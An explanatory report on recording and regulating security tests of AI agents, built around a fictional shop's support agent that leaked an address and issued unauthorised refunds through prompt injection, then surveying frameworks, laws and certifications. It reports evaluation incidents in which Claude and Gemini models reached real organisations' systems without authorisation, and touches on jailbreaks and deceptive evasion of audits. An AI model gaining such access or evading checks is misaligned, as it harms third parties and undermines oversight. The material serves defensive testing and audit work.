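Many software companies rate ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns multiple-choice answers into a score from 0 to 10. Those answers can be hard to choose for an AI system. For the address leak, the rater can easily record that any customer could exploit it over the internet, but also has to decide whether the loss of an address is limited or serious, and whether the attack's complexity is low or high. In CVSS 3.1, complexity is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

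| | Limited loss of confidentiality | Serious loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| **Low attack complexity** | 4.3 (medium) | 6.5 (medium) |
| **High attack complexity** | 3.1 (low) | 5.3 (medium) |

The attack worked in seven of ten attempts. Low attack complexity describes the risk better than high, even though the attacker can't control the model's randomness, because the attacker can try again. At that success rate, two independent attempts would succeed at least once 91% of the time. The loss is limited for most customers but could be very serious for one who is hiding from a violent former partner.

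The main CVSS score also measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, so it doesn't readily cover a reply that helps somebody build a weapon. Scale AI's two scores, one for the request and one for the response, suit such replies better. A "critical" rating means something different in each system, so the report needs to name the scale used for each rating.

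The person who reports a flaw and the company that has to fix it often disagree about its severity rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and a co-author write that AI developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, set their own timetables for safeguard updates and don't guarantee any action. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which reports such flaws, so this is one side's account. The developers may know about other defences that make a flaw less dangerous.

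A record can preserve a disagreement with the developer over a score by giving the scale, the answers behind the score and who chose them, followed by the developer's own rating and reasons. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, where readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditors responded.

### Recording the whole test

A list of findings doesn't show what the testers looked for or how hard they looked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) surveyed red-teaming in industry and research, and found large differences in what people tested, who did it with what resources, and which decisions the results informed. The purpose was often vague. The shop's report should therefore begin with the decision it is meant to inform:

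| Field | Entry for the shop's test |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the agent open to customers |
| Threat model | A stranger or customer who wants other people's data or unauthorised refunds, and has no staff account |
| Scope | The chat window, account pages, and email and refund tools, but not email attachments |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, without the source code or system prompt |
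| Testers | Two penetration testers, 80 hours in total, neither with experience of payment fraud |
| Independence | The shop chose the testers, paid them a fixed fee and could correct factual errors but not conclusions |
| Attack coverage | 100 attacks, ten times each, all in English and all through the chat window |
| Results | 50 real successes in the first scan, none confirmed in the scan after the repairs, and one address leak found by the testers |
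| Human checks | All 1,000 responses in the first scan, but only the 20 or so alerts in the second |
| Limits | Nobody repeated the human test after the repairs |
| Out of date if | The model, the system prompt, a tool, its permissions or the refund software changes |

The threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what access they start with. A result that is valid for one attacker may not apply to another. For example, this test provides no evidence about a dishonest employee.

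*AI security testing*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends setting minimum criteria for coverage in advance. It says testers should record which layers of the system they tested, how deeply and with how many inputs, and should report the types of threat they didn't test. The guide treats those gaps as findings, so the shop's report would list the untested email attachments among its results, where a busy reader is more likely to see them than in a closing paragraph about limits.

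The second scan's null result, "none confirmed", needs the same care because someone read only about 20 of the 1,000 responses.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how to describe access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin by explaining that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly light, which makes clear that they did not test the model. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, that it removed nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions.

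The other review, which estimated how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, had a problem that security testers face too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check. The table doesn't fix that, but it shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust.

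Payment can influence testers even if their fee doesn't depend on the results, because they may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to move towards arrangements in which the audited company doesn't pay them directly. They also point out that other professions often limit one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, though this may be impractical because so few companies build leading AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

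An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies have given it model access and free usage, which also support its research. An evaluator that annoys a company could lose both. The test report should therefore list free access as well as fees.

The last field is a rule for when the report's conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend listing the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and defining in advance which changes require a new review. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to require one.

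After a model is updated, an old report can overstate its weaknesses in one domain and understate them in another. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found that the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

The shop's rule also has a practical weakness, because the provider may update the model without telling anyone. The engineer could rerun a small fixed set of attacks every week and treat a clear shift in the results as a sign that the model has changed. She could also set a date when the report expires even if she has noticed no change.

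### From evidence to a claim

Customers want to know whether their data is safe, and neither record shows this directly. An assurance case addresses the question with a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects them and states its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues describe a common type, the safety case, which engineers in safety-critical industries use to argue that a system is safe.

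The shop's claim could be: *outsiders cannot make the support agent disclose another customer's records*. It first has to define the terms. "Outsiders" are people without a staff account, including customers. "Disclose" covers emails and tool calls as well as chat replies. The argument then has four parts:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools return only the records of the customer who is logged in | A code review, and direct requests for other customers' records, all refused | System design |
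| Known attacks don't get around this limit | A scan that plants fake customer data and searches every reply, email and tool call for it | Scanner |
| Skilled testers who look for other routes don't find any | A new week of testing after the repairs, and the testers' 70% detection rate on planted flaws | People |
| Customers are using the version the testers attacked | Release records and a fixed model version | System design |

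Only the first part can support the claim that the agent "cannot" reveal another customer's records. Even if all 1,000 attempts in a scan fail, attacks could still succeed occasionally, and one success would disprove the claim. But if the tools never give the agent those records, no message can make it reveal them. The scan then tests whether this limit works in practice, and the human testers look for a tool or database that the designers forgot.

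The evidence for the limit has to come from the software around the model. OWASP's testing guide recommends sending specially written tool requests to the access controls without going through the language model. It warns that a control only in the system prompt is not enforced against prompt injection. If the shop had fixed the address leak by telling the agent to ignore the field that customers can edit, the first part of the argument would have no support, even if the attack then failed 40 times in a row.

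Human judgement matters outside the third part too. Suppose a stranger asks whether an email address belongs to a customer and the agent confirms it. A search for planted data might miss this, even though the agent has revealed something private. A person has to decide whether this counts as disclosing a record, and the shop should write down the decision before the test.

The claim would fail if the agent's email-search tool used a staff account that can read every customer's messages. Only the model's refusals would then protect those messages, so an outsider who found the right wording could read them, even if every direct request to the record-lookup tool had been refused and every scan result was accurate. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every tool the agent can use and each tool's permissions.

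If the shop can't rule out such a tool, it has to make a weaker claim that the evidence supports, even though this is less reassuring to customers. It could say that two skilled testers spent a week looking for a way to obtain another customer's records and found none, and that none of 100 known attacks worked when each was tried ten times.

### Four published frameworks

Several organisations have proposed what testers should do and record. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. The existing frameworks have different purposes, so a test can satisfy one and leave out much of what another requires.

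OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) is the closest match to the shop's test. It covers models, applications and agents, and divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that OWASP released for comment in July. The draft's reporting metrics included attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k, which resembles garak's hit@k. If the recall and false-positive rate describe the evaluator, a reader can use them to correct the success rate. The draft also called for a consistent risk scale. Testers would supply a way to detect each confirmed attack, and developers would add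 successful attacks to the automated tests they run on new versions. The shop could add the refund attack to its own tests to check whether a later release has the same flaw.

Brundage and colleagues are concerned with whole companies. An audit report would cover the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended repairs. It would also state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the auditors have in their conclusions:

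| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly through the model's programming interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to the system's workings | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
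| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The proposal dates from January 2026. By then, auditors had already tried AAL-1 in early pilots, but the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, so few online shops will order one. A shop can still borrow the idea of stating what a test would have missed. But a level combines time, access and independence in one label. If a tester had full access for only a week, for example,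 a reader would need those details separately to judge the test.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is much less demanding. Timm and colleagues define it to mean that known or easily discovered jailbreaks should not reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. In a later version, FAR.AI plans to add attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

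According to Timm and colleagues, a model that passes this standard may still be insecure, since the standard omits many attacks, subjects and kinds of failure. A model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, because people can jailbreak it with common methods that better engineering could have stopped.

A short summary can leave out what the test counted as a successful attack. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". But FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so one that worked on half of the requests in a domain would not have counted. The result therefore doesn't show that the two models refused every request.

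The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses a narrower question, how to evaluate technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That is useful to a developer whose safety case relies on refusals and filters. The shop's case relies mainly on permissions, so even an excellent evaluation of the model's safeguards would not cover the email-search tool.

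### Did the test stay in bounds?

Testing can itself cause harm. The shop's scan and the engineer's reruns produced 15 unauthorised refunds, and a scan of a live agent could send email to real customers. The report should list the accounts and systems the testers were allowed to touch and everything the test changed, and explain how somebody checked that it touched nothing else.

The need for this became clear in 2026, when models under evaluation reached real organisations through misconfigured tests run with Irregular, a company that assesses models for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One incident exposed several hundred rows of real data, and another affected 15 real systems.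 Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar cases. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Anthropic and Irregular had overlooked the Claude incidents until Anthropic's review in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic believes that checking internet access before the tests, monitoring the logs live, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

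Only six of the 141,006 runs were like this, so reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed them. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Software can instead check the network records of every run for connections to addresses outside an approved list.

The public record still has gaps. Constantin writes that the incidents happened in May and that Irregular told the developers about them in late July. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April and says it found them itself and notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers to "a few interactions" without giving a number. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that when a reporter asked whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing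 and declined to give details. A log dating each incident, its discovery and each notification would have settled most of these questions.

If a model spends a run attacking a real company instead of the fictional target, its score doesn't measure what the testers intended. They have to exclude or repeat the run, and the report should include the number of runs affected.

"No incidents" is too short an entry, because it would also have looked true to Anthropic in June. The shop's entry could read, "We used only test accounts. There were fifteen unauthorised refunds, all reversed. We checked outgoing email and network records for every run and found no contact with real customers."

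## What do regulators ask for?

The shop designed its own tests and decided what to report. Few of the new AI laws would have changed that, because they mainly cover companies that develop the largest models or sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Even those companies can usually choose between scanning a model and paying people to attack it. Two older sets of security rules, one for payment cards and one for financial firms, require both.

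### Scans and attacks as separate duties

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. It has separate requirements for vulnerability scans and penetration tests, and meeting one doesn't excuse a business from the other.

The scans must run at least every three months and after any significant change. For systems that face the internet, a scanning company approved by the standard's governing council must run the quarterly scan. A system generally fails if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. Three of the four scores that the shop's address leak could receive would fail and the fourth, 3.1, would pass, so the result could depend on the rater's judgement. A business can dispute an alert as a false positive by sending evidence to the scanning company, which is a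 kind of human validation, but only of the alerts.

The penetration test must take place at least once a year and after any significant change, and must cover networks and applications. The council's guidance describes it as a manual process that may include automated tools. The tester can be an employee, but must be independent of the people who run the systems. After repairs, the tester must repeat the attack.

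This standard probably applies to the shop, since it takes card payments. The yearly test has to include the support agent if the agent can reach card data or affect that data's security. But a shop that leaves all card handling to a payment company usually needs only the quarterly outside scans.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, makes a similar distinction. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. The law lists scans, source-code reviews and penetration tests among the methods they can use.

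Firms that the authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, usually every three years. A specialist first studies who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a small group there knows about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders go through the attacks together.

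DORA also regulates the testers. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing. A firm may use its own staff if the authority approves, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must always hire outside testers. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems. If an AI agent supports one of a bank's critical functions, the test could include it.

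### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* requires the model's developer to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty covers the model, so the required testing wouldn't reveal a fault in the software that another company builds around it.

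Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, the developer's records must include the evaluation results, criteria and metrics and, where applicable, how the developer arranged "internal and/or external adversarial testing". A developer can therefore do the testing itself, and neither text requires a person to carry out or check the attacks. A good automated scan might be enough, unless it falls short of the state of the art.

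The developer must give this record to the Commission's AI Office on request, but doesn't have to publish it. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to information about its capabilities and limits. The Act's list of what they must receive doesn't include adversarial test results, so the shop would have no right to see them.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show they comply. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a safety and security chapter that covers evaluation before release, adversarial testing, and monitoring after release. Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside organisations evaluate the model.

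The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

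Signatories must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are too few to validate it. In the shop's first scan, five random responses would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of the 60 alerts, and a 5% chance of including at least one of the ten successful attacks that the evaluator missed. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which it would need to estimate an error rate.

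The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and used it within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests to developers about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and dates them to August 29. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24 and is probably the better source because his firm represents model developers. It adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

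In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq links that number to separate requests about training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security. Arab48 points out that a request doesn't establish a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

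### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a university. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists attacks they should withstand where relevant, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't name prompt injection, though some prompt injections would fit the second description.

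Synack, which sells security testing, argues in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* that high-risk systems need adversarial testing to prove that they can withstand real attacks. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to resist attacks but doesn't name a test. Article 9 requires developers to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance, and the developers choose the thresholds.

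Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system to include the testing procedures and metrics, the cybersecurity measures, the test logs, and reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The logs are especially useful because an authority could search them for successful attacks that the evaluator missed. But most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the logs before the product goes on sale.

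These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys.

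The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Authorities presume that a developer meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised for this law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Until the EU recognises such a standard, each developer has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate" cybersecurity.

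The shop's support agent isn't a high-risk system, because customer service isn't one of the listed uses. If the shop has European customers, the EU's data protection law still requires it to test its security measures regularly, but lets the shop choose the type of test.

### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a template. Each focuses on catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An address leak by a support agent would fall far below that threshold.

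California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. This gives developers a reason to hire outside assessors. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither state has an equivalent of Illinois's yearly independent audit.

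The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires that audit from January 1, 2028. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The auditor needs experience with experts in the safety of such models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

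The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on risk management, including whether it followed its own published plan. The audit report must explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the method. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees this as a shift from documenting processes to demonstrating that they work. But a process can work as planned and still miss flaws. If the published plan relies on automated scans, the auditor can confirm that the scans took place even if no one has attacked the model by hand.

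The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of published documents, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General are entitled only to a redacted copy under the audit clause, although another part of the law covers cases where they hold unredacted ones.

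Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

Two other California bills deal with who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that private organisations, overseen by the state, certify developers' safeguards, which would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither had become law by the end of 2025. Under any audit requirement, a developer can look for the least demanding auditor, and both bills address this weakness.

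### Voluntary testing at the federal level

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have both an internal team and an outsider check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee the monitoring and both checks.

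The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitment to use "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording would cover an auditor who only reads documents as well as an evaluator who attacks the model, so METR's light review of Anthropic's risk report, which involved no testing, could plausibly count. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

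Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. But the accord sets no qualifications for the outside party, which supports her concern. The accord also seems unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law or guidance document only if that document requires audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

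The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the companies plan to develop standards together. On October 4, the president also announced a task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027.

Under a separate scheme, the federal government tests models before release. Crowell & Moring trace it to a June 2026 presidential order that set up voluntary government checks of the most advanced models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but doesn't plan to publish how it evaluates them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs are unhappy about the secrecy.

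Keeping the attacks secret stops a developer from training its model to pass the test. The government could still publish who did the testing, how long it lasted and how the testers defined success without revealing the attacks. Outsiders need that information to tell whether a model passed a thorough human attack or a short automated scan.

Voluntary access can also end suddenly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a report that, in September 2026, the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute's director had separately confirmed that no organisation outside the US received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release.

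The 2024 *Generative AI Profile*, voluntary guidance from the standards institute NIST, describes red teams made up of experts, members of the public, both, or people working with AI. It suggests that AI-led testing can cost less than using human testers alone, and that people and AI may be better at eliciting different kinds of harm. But it doesn't prescribe a mix of the two.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

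The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, fits the shop's situation most closely because it covers ordinary products as well as the largest models. Its 13 principles are voluntary, but they use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Developers "shall" test every model, application or system before release, and the company that operates a system "shall" test it before deployment. Both "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. Developers "should" share their findings with the operator, which would give the shop results that the AI Act doesn't entitle it to see. A company can therefore meet every requirement without using independent testers or sharing its findings.

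ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then a European standard, EN 304 223. A customer can make the standard's "shall" clauses binding by writing them into a contract, and can add the "should" clauses if it wants independent testers. Following EN 304 223 doesn't create a presumption that a product complies with the AI Act, because the EU asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the Act's harmonised standards.

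### Do AI rules draw the same line?

| Rules | Who must comply | Security testing | Role of people and outsiders | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PCI DSS** | Businesses that handle card data | Quarterly scans and a yearly penetration test | An approved company scans from outside, and an independent tester attacks | Banks and card companies, through compliance reports |
| **DORA** | EU financial firms | Yearly tests, plus a threat-led attack every three years for selected firms | Qualified testers attack, with outsiders at least every third time | Financial authorities |
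| **AI Act, systemic risk** | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | No human or outside role required | AI Office, on request |
| **EU code of practice** | Developers that sign it | Evaluations that can include red teaming | Outside organisations evaluate, with two exceptions | AI Office |
| **AI Act, high risk** | Developers of systems for listed uses | Tests against thresholds the developer sets | Usually no outside role | Authorities, on request |
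| **Illinois SB 315** | Large developers of the most powerful models | Yearly audit of compliance, with no prescribed attack | An outside auditor | The public and the state, with redactions |
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | Similar developers in California and New York | The developer's own risk assessments | Outside role optional, but the developer must describe it | The public, in summary |
| **White House accord** | Six companies, voluntarily | Assessment of controls and monitoring | An outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board |
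| **UK code and ETSI standard** | Developers and operators, voluntarily | Tests before release and deployment | Independent testers recommended | Operators, as a recommendation |

None of these AI rules requires a scan and a human attack as two separate tests. They more often distinguish between testers inside and outside the company, but either can run an automated scanner such as garak or attack the product by hand. Independence makes it less likely that somebody hides a bad result, but it doesn't determine which failures the test can find.

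Payment companies could write separate requirements for scanning and penetration testing because the two did fairly distinct jobs. An ordinary scanner looked mainly for known flaws, and a person tried to exploit and combine them. The boundary is less clear for AI systems, because a language model used for testing can write new attacks, adapt to replies and exploit what it finds. Anyone writing a rule that requires a "manual" test would have to decide whether a test counts as manual when a person directs an AI agent that carries out the attacks.

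### Method or outcome?

A rule can prescribe a method, such as a yearly penetration test, or an outcome, such as adequate protection of customers' records. The main argument for prescribing an outcome is that methods go out of date. In Lin and colleagues' network test, an AI agent beat nine of the ten professionals, but a rule that required a human tester would not have counted the agent's work. In 2024, regulators could also have concluded from Scale AI's study that only people were good at multi-turn attacks, but automated tools now carry out such attacks routinely.

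An outcome rule also rewards better design. A company that spends its budget limiting which records its tools can return may be safer than one that pays for a yearly test attack but leaves the tools' access unrestricted. A company can also satisfy a method rule with poor work, for example by hiring the cheapest tester for two days. DORA guards against this by requiring testers to have a minimum level of experience and the test attack to last 12 weeks, but few online shops could afford either.

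But an outcome rule needs a measurable outcome. Suppose a law capped the attack success rate at 5%. The shop, whose first scan reported 6%, could comply just by adding attacks that never work or by changing the evaluator. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the attacks and the evaluator, which amounts to prescribing a method.

Very low limits are also impractical to test. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds would take about three million independent attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to the mix of attacks tested. A regulator could instead punish actual leaks, but would then act only after customers had been harmed, and might never learn of a theft that went unnoticed. A regulator can much more easily check whether a competent tester spent a week on the system.

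For AI systems, the stronger argument is for requiring a minimum set of tests but allowing substitutes. Companies would rerun a scan after each significant change and have skilled people attack the product at longer intervals, because scans and human testers can find different failures. A company could replace either test if it showed that the substitute worked at least as well, for instance by finding as many planted flaws. Requiring two human testers for every minor chatbot would be excessive, so the minimum should depend on what the system can access and do.

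PCI DSS already works somewhat like this. Since version 4.0, most of its requirements have included an objective that a business can meet in its own way. The business must document its alternative, analyse the risk and test that the alternative works, and an assessor then designs checks for it. The PCI council intends this route for organisations with mature risk management, and a small business would probably spend less by hiring the testers.

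## What can a customer rely on?

Suppose the shop stops maintaining its own support agent and plans to buy one from a supplier. The engineer is now the customer. The supplier sends her a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 badge, a listing in the STAR for AI registry and a link to a dashboard showing a 2% attack success rate. It doesn't send the logs, the attacks or the testers' findings. She has to work out whether anybody attacked the agent she is about to buy, and how well.

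### What four certificates cover

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's internal controls, such as rules about who can read customer data. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The security testing company Software Secured explains that a Type 1 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report typically covers six to twelve months. Each supplier designs its own controls to meet the criteria, according to Synack's *Penetration Testing for SOC 2 Compliance*, so two suppliers with clean reports may have quite different controls.

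Netragard, which sells penetration tests, says that SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require one, though the guidance that accompanies criterion CC4.1 names penetration testing as one way to check that controls work. A supplier that paid for a test may have had its website and network tested but not its agent. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that agent-specific risks such as prompt injection fall outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA has proposed new criteria, but the 2017 criteria, with explanatory notes revised in 2022, still applied in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

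ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside certification body checks that the supplier has suitable policies, responsibilities and processes. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. The audit covers the organisation, so the supplier can earn the certificate without anyone attacking the agent.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the engineer wants because it includes attacks on a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international body of financial authorities, reproduces the July 2026 version. That version calls for adversarial testing, including prompt injection and jailbreaks, and for outside experts to test the agent's tool calls, both at least every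 three months. AIUC's example of a risk is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, so a competent test should at least look for a flaw like the one the shop repaired.

AIUC runs the attacks and issues the certificate. Once a year, an auditor accredited by AIUC collects evidence about the supplier's other controls. The compliance firm Schellman (2026), the first such auditor, says that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios. That number doesn't show how varied the scenarios are or who checks the verdicts.

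Zeltser warns that suppliers can satisfy some AIUC-1 controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. The July text supports this for misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, where a supplier may "implement or document" guardrails. It supports the warning less for harmful outputs, because outside experts are supposed to test those every three months.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit, runs STAR for AI, a scheme with a public registry. According to CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a supplier reaches Level 1 by answering a questionnaire about its controls, without an outside audit. It can then earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if software validates the answers. A buyer could easily mistake that badge for evidence that software had tested the agent.

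Level 2 of STAR for AI adds an independent assessment, usually alongside another audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for model providers mentions adversarial testing only "where applicable".

The requirements for Level 2 have also changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the version launched in November 2025, which combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the questionnaire and automated scoring. Suppliers can now also reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, without holding ISO/IEC 42001.

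| | What the assessor examines | Who assesses it | How often | Attacks on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2** | Controls the supplier designed | An accounting firm | One date, or typically a period of 6–12 months | Optional |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | How the supplier manages AI | A certification body | Normally every year, in a three-year cycle | Not needed for the certificate |
| **AIUC-1** | A particular agent and its controls | AIUC tests, and an accredited auditor reviews evidence | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit | Yes |
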